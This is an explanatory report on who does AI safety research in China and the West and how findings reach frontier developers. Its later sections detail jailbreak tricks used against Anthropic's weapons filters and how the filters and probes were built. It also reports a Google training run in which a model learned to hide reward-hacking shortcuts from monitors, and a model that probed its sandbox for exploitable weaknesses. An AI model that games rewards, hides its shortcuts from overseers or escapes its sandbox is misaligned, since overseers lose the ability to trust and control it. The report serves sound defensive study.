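# Who Does AI Safety Research in China and the West, and How It Reaches the Companies Building Frontier Models

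## The two arrangements and the steps from research to practice

AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it now concerns frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Most of these companies are American or Chinese. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes 64.5 percent of the notable models of 2024 to the United States and 24.2 percent to China.

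In China, universities and state laboratories (research institutes that the central or a local government founded or mainly funds) publish most of the work on severe risks. Of 28 leading Chinese research groups in July 2026, 20 were at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). In the United States and Britain, much of the best-known work is in-house research, in which a developer's staff study its own models. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares five large Western companies with six leading American universities and finds that the companies dominate citations in safety and reliability.

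The division matters because a university cannot change how Alibaba trains, tests and releases its models, so someone has to get the university's research into the company. Transfer means that a research finding becomes part of a developer's safety practice, which covers safety training, tests, safeguards, release decisions and disclosure for the developer's own models. An in-house team starts much closer to that practice, but it works for the company whose models it is judging.

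### Frontier safety and content safety

Frontier safety research is technical work on severe risks from advanced models and ways to reduce them. The risks include misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, deception by a model, and loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers similar risks: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

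Content safety means keeping a model's output within legal, political and social limits, and it is the older concern of Chinese AI regulation. The central text is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. It lists 31 risks and requires that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers contain none of them. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by the analyst Bit Wise, found that the 2024 draft reserved its most rigorous tests for political content. The draft also omitted an earlier document's reference to models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons.

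Some requests fall under both headings, such as a user asking a chatbot how to make a toxic gas. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) describes a set of test questions launched in April 2024 by China's AI Industry Alliance and CAICT, a think tank inside the industry ministry. The questions deal mostly with content but include hazardous chemicals under violations of law. A model passes a content test if it declines to answer. A frontier safety researcher also asks whether the model still declines when the user puts the question in the past tense or splits it into ten innocent-looking ones, and, if it does answer, whether the answer would let a novice do anything that a textbook would not.

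*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) explains that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese "safety evaluation" may therefore concern political speech, data protection, dangerous capabilities or some mixture. Content control and frontier safety also use some of the same tools, such as filtering training data, teaching a model to refuse and keeping a bank of test questions, so a Chinese developer with years of content work already has some of what it would need to apply a frontier safety finding. Official attention to catastrophic risks has also grown. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found more discussion of them in the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document, than in the first.

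### The institutions

Three Chinese universities matter most for what follows. At Peking University, Yang Yaodong works on alignment, the problem of making a model's behaviour match human intentions. Tsinghua University has several groups, including one under Huang Minlie and another that studies attacks on AI systems. Fudan University's language-processing laboratory has worked on unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model. All three universities helped draft the national content standard, along with Alibaba's cloud company and DeepSeek, so researchers and developers in China do at least sit on the same committees.

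Shanghai AI Laboratory is the state laboratory most involved in the work this section describes. Its main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the think tank IAPS, and safety is not its stated focus. It has nonetheless built tests for weapons misuse and manipulation, and its own risk assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Ren and colleagues), covers seven areas of severe risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a national working group on AI safety standards.

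Six Chinese developers recur throughout:

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models.
- DeepSeek is a younger company best known for its R1 model.
- Moonshot AI makes Kimi.
- Zhipu, which also uses the name Z.ai, makes the GLM models.
- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, makes Hunyuan.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot and a model unit called Seed.

ByteDance is a partial exception to the Chinese pattern. *The State of AI Safety in China* counted one of its teams among the country's eleven key safety groups in 2024, although the researchers who did the relevant work were based in the United States.

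Several of these companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify because the trained parameters (the "weights") are public. China Daily names DeepSeek R1, Qwen, Hunyuan-Large and Kimi as examples.

The main Western developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All three keep the weights of their strongest models private. Outside evaluators are the nonprofits, firms, university groups and government institutes that test developers' models. METR, an American nonprofit, measures what models can do on their own. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that began as "AI Safety Institutes" in late 2023.

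China also has evaluators, including CAICT, which invites companies to register for safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. China's official counterpart to the British and American institutes is CnAISDA, a network of existing institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed the network mainly to take part in international discussions, which leaves its influence within China in doubt. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group and the source of many figures on the Chinese field, also carries ideas between China and the United States. Its staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October 2026, as Maxwell reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (2026).

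### Five steps of transfer

A finding that ends up changing what a developer does, in a way the public can verify, has to get through five steps.

| Step | What happens | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Researchers learn something about a risk or a way to reduce it | Skilled staff and a model that shows the problem | The result holds only for the model they studied |
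| Working method | Researchers turn the finding into a technique that works on a large model | Computing power and access to the model's weights or training | The technique stops working at scale, or spoils the model for ordinary use |
| Adoption | A developer builds the technique into its training, tests or safeguards | Staff who can change the developer's systems, and more computing power | Nobody inside takes it up, or a product deadline comes first |
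| Release power | A bad safety result delays or changes a release | Authority over the launch | Managers see the result and launch anyway |
| Disclosure | The developer publishes enough for outsiders to check | A duty or a reason to publish, and outsiders with access | The developer publishes a claim without the test behind it |

The steps don't always happen in this order. Researchers often publish at the start, and a test can go into use before anyone has a fix for the problem it detects.

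Companies have the advantage in the early steps. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers also have internal systems more capable than anything outsiders can use. Developers know which safety problems came up in training, while professors usually learn of them when a company chooses to disclose them. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that universities cannot get data and computing power on terms comparable to those companies get. Public money helps a little. The UK institute's Alignment Project, a £15 million fund, offers grants of up to £1 million and computing credits, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*.

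Open-weight models weaken this advantage. Research groups at Fudan and Berkeley can both download a large Qwen model and retrain it without asking Alibaba, if they can get enough chips, but neither can do that with Claude or Gemini. Chinese academics therefore have better access to the weights of the leading Chinese models than American academics have to those of the leading American ones.

At the adoption stage, even an in-house team has to compete for resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) divides a developer's chips among serving customers, building stronger models and making models safer. Its reference case gives safety research 5 percent, building stronger models 50 percent and serving customers 45 percent. Those shares are assumptions, not figures from any company's accounts, but the conflict is real because chip time used for a safety experiment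 earns no immediate revenue.

The two systems differ most in form in who has power over a model's release. Western developers mostly rely on safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, none of them Chinese. Some of the policies are strict on paper. The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy requires the company to halt development after a "Critical" rating until specified safeguards are in place. But the company that wrote the rule also applies it, and Bengio and colleagues note that a developer can lose market share by delaying a release for more testing. To make the process stricter, the European Union's code of practice asks signatories to base go/no-go decisions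 on whether the risks are acceptable and to assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

In China, regulators can block a public chatbot from launching. Developers must give cyberspace regulators access to the model before launch, and both the provincial and the national regulator must approve it, according to Concordia AI's review of 2024. METR and UK AISI have no such power. However, the Chinese regulators' tests have dealt mainly with content, so their veto does little to put frontier safety findings into practice unless someone adds those findings to the tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries the bodies that know most about testing models often lack authority, and the bodies with authority lack the capacity to test.

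Developers usually disclose their safety tests and safeguards in a system card, a document they publish with a model. A good system card lets an outsider repeat a test or at least spot a gap.

### One finding from two starting points

Many models refuse a dangerous request when it is stated plainly but answer it when the user rewords it. To illustrate the steps from research to practice, suppose researchers find a new training method that teaches the model to judge what its answer would enable, whatever the wording. Dangerous answers to reworded requests for weapons advice fall from 30 in 100 to 5 in 100, but refusals of legitimate chemistry questions rise from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100.

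A team inside a company tries the method on a small internal model, gets the result above and asks for chips to repeat the test on the company's next model. If a product team has first claim on the chips, the work may stop there. If the request succeeds, the team can use records of real attempted misuse, which no university has, and can talk to the engineers who run the final stage of training. Those engineers will complain that the model refuses legitimate questions from chemistry students. The team adjusts the method, false refusals drop to 2 in 100, and the company uses the method in its next model.

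Shortly before launch, a test shows that the model still gives dangerous answers in one area of biology. What happens next depends on who has the authority to delay the launch. If the safety framework requires a fix and a senior person enforces it, the launch slips by two weeks. If not, the launch goes ahead and the team's work produces only a memo. After a fix, the system card may report the lower rate of dangerous answers without describing the method. Customers then benefit, but rival developers learn almost nothing.

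If a university group has the same idea, a doctoral student tests it on a small open-weight model and publishes the paper and code within months. Anyone can then check the result, including engineers at rival companies. The next steps are slower. The group has to rent chips to show that the method works on a large model, and even then it is testing someone else's finished model without seeing the training data. An engineer at a model developer has to notice the paper among dozens that month, rebuild the method for a different training process and persuade colleagues that the extra refusals are worth it. The student could help, but has no access to the company's systems without an internship, a joint project or a job there.

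The university group has no say over the launch, and if the developer drops the method after a week, the group may never hear of it. But unlike the company team, the group can publish a finding that a famous model fails the test, and the company's managers cannot block publication.

Even after a developer adopts a safeguard, if it releases the model's weights, users can download the model and retrain it to remove the refusals. The developer cannot recall those copies. A safeguard that works well in the company's own chatbot may therefore do little for the downloaded version, so the decision to release matters more than it would for a model that stays on the company's servers.

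The number of papers alone doesn't show which arrangement carries more findings to adoption, release power and disclosure, because the share of findings put into practice also matters. For example, a hypothetical system that produces 100 findings and adopts one in fifty changes two things about its models, while one that produces 20 and adopts one in four changes five. The findings also need to be worth adopting, and a company that picks its own research topics may have a high adoption rate partly because its researchers avoid awkward topics.

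Adoption is also hard to study because outsiders see it mostly through disclosure, and Chinese developers disclose little. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that a review of 857 releases by nine of these developers found no safety disclosure for 813, though the companies could have run tests in private. If DeepSeek doesn't disclose that it uses a method, outsiders can't tell whether it adopted the method quietly or nobody there ever read about it.

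## Who publishes the research

Most comparisons of the two systems start with published papers, because anyone can count them, while outsiders can rarely see a developer adopt a method. Universities publish most of the frontier safety research in China, as is commonly assumed. Western companies write a minority of the West's papers, but they receive most of the citations and do nearly all the work that needs an unreleased model. The usual view that companies produce most Western safety research is therefore only partly right.

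### Chinese papers and research groups

Concordia AI keeps the main database of Chinese frontier safety papers. For the May 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, it collected papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from April 2023 onwards. To be included, a paper needed a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and had to study either large general-purpose models or AI models built for scientific research. Concordia acknowledges that the second condition excludes a lot of safety work on smaller models. It counted nearly 15 qualifying papers a month over the latest six months, compared with 6 a month over the previous seven months.

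The 2026 edition, which Concordia AI published on 14 July 2026, counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes. These are single months, and preprints tend to bunch around conference deadlines, so the figures don't give a precise growth rate. But April doesn't look unusual, since the host of *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode from summer 2026, looked through Concordia's database and put output at 50 to 60 papers a month. Chinese output has therefore roughly quadrupled in two years.

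Concordia identified the leading research groups by looking at the last two or three names on each paper. In computer science these are usually the senior people who guided the work, whom Concordia calls "anchor" authors. A group made the 2024 list if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, two fewer than in October 2023, because Concordia had made its criteria stricter. By July 2026 the number was 28, including 20 at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory alone had co-authored about one paper in ten.

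That leaves eight groups for state laboratories, companies and everyone else. This count doesn't measure the share of papers with a company author, which could be much higher than the share of groups that belong to companies. Peking University researchers, for instance, wrote with Tencent's WeChat AI team about backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) in AI agents that shop online or use software tools. A Tsinghua group worked with RealAI, a Chinese company, on images designed to fool Google's and OpenAI's chatbots.

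The corporate groups on the 2024 list also had weaker ties to China than it appears. One was ByteDance's US-based team, and another was Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. We can learn little from either about safety research inside Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### Western papers

No Western organisation keeps a database quite like Concordia's. The closest match in subject, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), covers only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It counts papers on building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Papers qualified if they appeared on a company's website or if their first author listed the company as an affiliation. The study found 80 papers between January 2022 and July 2024, or about 2.6 a month.

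Concordia's figure for early 2024 is almost six times as high, but it covers all of China, while the 80 papers come from three firms. A fair comparison would also need to include Western universities and nonprofits.

*AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 by country. It credits a country with every article that has at least one author at an organisation there. The United States had 11,829 articles and China 6,772. American output grew by 66 percent over the period and Chinese output by 365 percent. American articles averaged 48.1 citations each and Chinese articles 35.5.

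ETO clearly defines safety much more broadly than Concordia does, since its 6,772 articles over six years come to about 94 a month. Its count is still good evidence of relative size, and the American lead it shows is unusual, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts China ahead in both publications and citations for AI research as a whole. Safety is one of the parts of the field where China started behind and has been catching up.

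The only figures for 2026 are guesses. The host of The Cognitive Revolution asked AI chatbots how many safety papers the English-speaking countries produce and got answers from 50 to a few hundred a month. China's output already matches the lowest estimate but is several times smaller than the highest.

### Do companies write most of the Western papers?

ETO sorts papers by country, so its data don't show who employs the researchers. The best evidence on that comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, which compares Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They took papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used an OpenAI model to help identify those about safety and reliability. The universities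 produced 795 of these papers and the companies 383, about a third of the total.

Those totals depend on how one counts a paper with both company and university authors. For example, if a paper lists two company engineers first, then two doctoral students at a university, and finally the students' professor, four reasonable rules would each count it differently.

| Rule | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
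| Whole counting: every institution with an author gets one paper | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional counting: each institution gets its share of the authors | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| First author only | 0 | 1 |
| Last two or three authors | 1 | 0 |

Whole counting is simple, but adding up the columns counts the same paper twice. Fractional counting avoids this and splits citations in the same proportion, so if the paper has 100 citations, the university gets 60 and the company 40. The first-author rule is close to the one Delaney and colleagues used. The bottom row shows Concordia's rule for identifying research groups, which probably favours universities because a professor who supervises a joint project is usually the last author, even when company engineers did much of the work.

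Internships can also change the score. If one of the two students spent the summer at the company and lists it as their affiliation, the fractional score reverses to 0.4 for the university and 0.6 for the company, although the same five people did the same work. Strauss and colleagues allow each author only one institution, so they count a student who lists both under only one.

At least in their data, the universities publish more than the companies under either counting rule. Fractional counting cuts the universities from 795 papers to 438 and the companies from 383 to 255. The universities lose proportionally more, presumably because their researchers write more often with people outside the sample, so the companies' share rises from 33 to 37 percent. Google DeepMind is the one company that stands out on volume, with more safety and reliability papers than any single university in the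 comparison.

The true company share is probably lower than that, because the sample includes five of the world's richest AI companies but only six universities, none of them British, and no nonprofits or government institutes. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which maps the AI safety literature, gives some idea of how many such organisations there are. It added papers from organisations including three companies (Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta) and fifteen nonprofits, university centres and public bodies, among them the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and UK AISI. These are counts of organisations rather than papers, and Google DeepMind publishes far more than a small nonprofit.

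The companies' share might be larger if someone counted only papers on severe risks. "Safety and reliability" also includes a lot of work outside frontier safety, on topics such as bias and copyright, and universities do more of that work. Nobody seems to have published the narrower count for all Western authors. To reach a majority, though, the companies would need a much larger share than they have under the broad definition, and the count would also include nonprofits, many of which work only on severe risks.

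The two systems may differ more in their nonprofits than in their companies. According to the host of Cognitive Revolution, Chinese universities do the work that nonprofits do in the United States, where a few people with an unpopular idea and one wealthy patron could spend years on it. China has few such groups, which Nick Corvino, in an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk cited by EconoTimes, attributes to limited philanthropy and a shortage of full-time jobs outside established institutions. In one sign of change, Tsinghua opened an AI safety hub in July 2026, apparently with philanthropic money, and its founders named Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London as models. For now, though, a Chinese researcher who wants to work on loss of control usually needs a university post or a place at a state laboratory.

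### Citations and access

Company papers are cited much more often than university papers. Using fractional counting, Strauss and colleagues credit the five companies with 1,527 papers and 119,845 citations across all generative AI research, or 78 citations per paper. The six universities have 3,578 papers but only 78,858 citations, or 22 per paper. The companies' lead is even larger within safety and reliability research. Even after adjusting for subject, the odds that a company paper is among the most cited 1 percent are about 4.5 times those of a university paper.

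This lead is harder to interpret because a handful of papers account for so much of it. The dataset accidentally lacks a citation record for OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions (Ouyang and colleagues), which has about 13,000 citations. OpenAI's recorded total for all its generative AI research is 17,709, so including that paper would have raised the total by nearly three quarters.

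The same paper shows another problem with citations, which is that a paper can be widely cited and influence the field without making a model less dangerous. Its method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people compare a model's answers and then trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers first developed the technique for safety, but that it also makes a model more helpful. Many people who cite the paper are presumably trying to build a better chatbot.

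Fame and money probably matter as well. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also finds that papers funded by big tech companies are more insular, which suggests that their lead in citations comes partly from well-funded researchers citing one another. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which company papers got more citations and more attention online. One of those studies found that joint papers by companies and universities were more likely than others to produce new and important knowledge, so the papers that are hardest to classify as company or university work may be among the most valuable.

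Companies have the greatest advantage in research that needs an unreleased model or private records. For example, a researcher studying when in training a model learns to deceive its testers needs saved copies of the model from different stages, which only the developer has. Strauss and colleagues list user logs, incident reports, training data and internal test results as materials that companies have and independent researchers mostly lack. Outsiders can do this kind of research only when a developer gives them access.

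Nobody has counted the papers that depend on privileged access, but companies very likely publish most of them. The common view that companies dominate Western safety research is therefore right about citations and work that needs privileged access, but wrong about the number of papers.

Chinese developers also have exclusive access to their own unreleased models and user logs. Unlike them, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published a fair amount of their internal research. If Chinese companies do similar work and don't publish it, part of the difference between the two systems is in publishing habits.

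### What each side studies

The table compares Concordia's description of Chinese research in *The State of AI Safety in China* with the topics of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues found. The categories match only roughly, and the data in both columns end in mid-2024.

| Topic | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Chinese papers |
|---|---|---|
| Training models with human feedback, and other alignment work | 39 percent for human feedback | Alignment is the largest category |
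| Mechanistic interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 24 percent | Scarce |
| Robustness: keeping a model safe under attack or on unusual inputs | 13 percent | A strong area |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 percent | Growing, including chemical and biological misuse |
| Unlearning | 3 percent | Several groups |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | None | Several papers |

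The largest gap is in interpretability, and part of it comes from Concordia's selection rule, which leaves out small models. Researchers often do interpretability work on small models because it is easier to trace what each component does. Delaney and colleagues think the field suits universities well because it doesn't require the largest models. So the Chinese count probably misses some of the interpretability work that costs universities the least.

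The last row looks more like a real difference. In China, Fudan University researchers worked on getting AI agents to keep up with changing social norms, and a Tsinghua University group built an attack on teams of AI agents that play different roles. The three Western companies had no paper in this category, though DeepMind had studied interactions between AI systems in general. Delaney and colleagues expected company research on the subject to remain limited because companies have little commercial reason to do it, and thought progress might depend on governments, philanthropists and academics.

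However, the table compares companies in one country with mostly university groups in another, so it can't separate the effect of the country from the effect of the employer. An American university's research might look more like Fudan's than like OpenAI's. Strauss and colleagues hold the country roughly constant, and in their comparison the employer matters a lot. Company papers concentrate on alignment and testing before release, while universities do far more on bias. Universities also have 53 papers that mention misinformation, spam or phishing, against 8 from the companies, and 36 on finance against 9. The two are nearly even on factual and coding errors, at 28 and 24. Companies have a direct commercial interest in fixing those errors, since customers notice them.

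Some Chinese research topics reflect local priorities. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES test checks for harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. Researchers at Fudan and ByteDance have worked on watermarks that identify AI-written text. Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that advanced AI could escape human control, but ranks the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon. The host of The Cognitive Revolution found Chinese researchers less speculative than American ones and more interested in reliability and in protecting children.

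Judging by the papers, though, Chinese and Western research has converged a good deal since 2024. In December 2024 a Chinese group reported that AI systems could copy themselves without human help, a subject the American nonprofit Palisade Research also studies. Another Chinese paper, *Evaluation Faking*, examined in May 2025 whether models behave differently when they recognise a safety test, which also concerns Anthropic. *DeceptionBench*, from October 2025, covers similar ground to the work of Apollo Research, a London nonprofit. By 2026 Chinese researchers had also published interpretability papers, including one on whether a model that gives morally acceptable answers represents moral differences internally at all. These examples show that Chinese academics now work on most of the risks that worry Western developers. The Cognitive Revolution host picked them to show a resemblance, however,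 so they can't establish what proportion of Chinese work is similar.

A Chinese developer therefore no longer has to rely on American papers for research on deception or self-replication. It can find some at a university in the same city, written by people its engineers may have studied with.

### What the counts leave out

Unpublished company research is the largest omission. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might not publish a result. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so publishing it could help a rival. Details of a safeguard could help someone break it. Foreign governments also read published papers. Sometimes the researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper.

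Companies may also be publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024 across their sample, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding work back for competitive reasons. If so, companies could publish fewer papers while doing more safety research.

OpenAlex, the large public database behind much of this research, contains no Anthropic papers because it omits work that companies post only on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues had to collect those papers separately. They also leave out system cards, although developers report many of their safety tests only there.

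The same applies to Chinese developers, probably more strongly, because the main Chinese list ranks groups by published papers and senior authors. A safety team at Moonshot AI or Zhipu that spends its year testing the company's next model would not appear on it. Of the 28 groups listed, 20 are at universities, which is good evidence of who publishes in China but weaker evidence of who does safety research there.

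Joint authorship and job moves also make it harder to separate companies from universities. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between their two groups, but they note that experts constantly move between universities and company laboratories. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* cites an earlier study which found that a quarter of AI researchers at five top research institutions went on to industry. Another study it cites found that 59 percent of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

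Researchers who move from universities to AI companies may do more to bring safety research into frontier models than their papers do. When a Berkeley student finishes a thesis on jailbreaks and joins Anthropic, the papers are still credited to Berkeley, but Anthropic now employs someone who can build the method into its next model.

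## How in-house research becomes practice at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are probably the best-documented case of in-house safety research that ended up in a commercial model. These filters work alongside the chatbot and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic published two papers on them, a year apart. The first version of the classifiers was far too strict to release.

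### Turning a list of rules into a filter

Users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reason in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a novice making a weapon needs detailed, correct answers at many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. A jailbreak that works once in ten tries therefore doesn't help a novice much.

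The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and it forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. It includes permitted topics so that the filter learns to let harmless chemistry questions through.

Anthropic then generates training examples with a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, by having it write questions and answers for each rule. Other programs translate and paraphrase the examples or wrap them in known jailbreaks, and a model invents new attacks. Anthropic also adds harmless conversations from contractors. To cover a new danger, the company edits the rules and generates new examples. A university could copy most of this, but it would have to start from an open-weight model whose refusals have been removed.

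The first system had two filters. One read the user's message. The other read the chatbot's answer as it appeared and, after every token (a word or piece of a word), estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Users could therefore start reading an answer without waiting for a check of the whole text.

### The first tests

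Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten weapons questions, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted as a success if a grading model scored it at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. After an estimated 4,720 hours of attacks, none of the 113 reports contained successful answers to all ten questions.

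However, this version refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The test therefore showed that a very strict filter can resist determined attackers, but the filter was not yet practical for a product.

Anthropic then built filters from a smaller model and permitted many more topics. In automated tests with chemical-weapons questions, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. The human attackers never tried this improved version, so their thousands of hours of testing apply to an earlier system, not the one with the low refusal rate.

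The human test also exposed an error in how Anthropic had installed the filter, which meant users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had detected harmful content. The error was unrelated to the research idea, and a university group testing only the filter would never have seen it.

### From the paper to the product

Anthropic did the work to meet commitments in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with filters of this kind, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give novices serious help with such weapons, and the policy required stronger safeguards in that case. The research therefore removed an obstacle to the launch. Companies have good reason to adopt research that helps them release a model, so this case is a weaker test of whether safety researchers can stop a launch.

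Attackers kept looking for gaps, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that worked. Some users scattered a forbidden question across computer code and told the model to put it back together. Others had the model answer in riddles or code names, which appeared harmless when a filter checked only the answer. Such tricks can make the model perform worse. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other.

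Anthropic's first fix was an "exchange" filter, which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. Anthropic then put a filter that uses less compute in front of it, so that the exchange filter only had to check suspicious conversations.

The largest saving came from a linear probe, a simple formula that takes the numbers Claude already computes while writing an answer and turns them into a score for harm. Claude has already done the expensive part, so the probe costs almost nothing. It reads every conversation and passes about 5.5 percent of them to a larger filter, and the system then combines the two scores:

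final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

Any filter that judges unfinished text faces a training problem, because a harmful answer and a harmless one can start with the same innocent paragraph, but the training label describes the whole answer. Simple training would push the probe towards a 50 percent estimate of harm for that paragraph. Anthropic instead gave the most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so innocent openings had little effect on training. It also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't block an answer.

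The table shows the results Cunningham and colleagues report. A serious failure is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Computing cost, with the older filters at 100 | Serious failures found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
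| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran it on real traffic in December 2025, its refusal rate was 0.05 percent. At that rate, it would block about 500 of every million requests, compared with 3,800 at the first paper's rate. The new design accounts for little of that improvement, since the older filters refused only 0.073 percent once they were retrained and given new thresholds.

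The fall in cost is much more impressive. If the older filters still added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model, the new system would add less than 1 percent.

The 1,736 hours of attacks are weaker evidence of robustness than they may seem. At the older filters' failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious failures, and Anthropic found one. The lower count is encouraging, but it could be due to chance. Skilled attackers outside the bounty programme used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-filter version in the third row.

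Anthropic has disclosed enough for a rival to build something similar, though the first paper leaves out some details to protect the system. Outsiders can attack the filters, as UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI did before the second paper came out, but they can't check the refusal rate without access to Anthropic's traffic.

### What only the developer can see

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers read this text to catch misbehaviour. One common kind is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

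*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model learned to mention them less often. Mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 percent, and the share of its shortcuts that it left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

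Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that the run was small and didn't feed into any released model, and that signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them in its reasoning. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, it would take 126 at the end and mention 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would see a modest improvement, although the model was cheating more and its hidden shortcuts had risen from 11 to 46.

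In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty very likely caused the change. Google cites the accident as a reason it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

OpenAI researchers had already reported the general effect in March 2025, from a deliberate experiment, and a university could study it with an open-weight model. But only Google could discover that its own training had applied the penalty by mistake, and it had records from before, during and after the mistake.

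Another Google finding depended on similar access. The Google DeepMind interpretability team took a version of Gemini that had been through only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The team trained it on Gemini's usual set of example answers, left out the later stages, and found that the model already had most of the safety properties they looked at. The team was surprised and said it would use the result in its future work.

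Companies also learn from their staff's use of a model before release. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that limited internal use had revealed problems its earlier tests had missed. Previous models stopped when they hit the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they run code, but the new one kept trying and could find a weakness to exploit.

### Using AI agents to do the research

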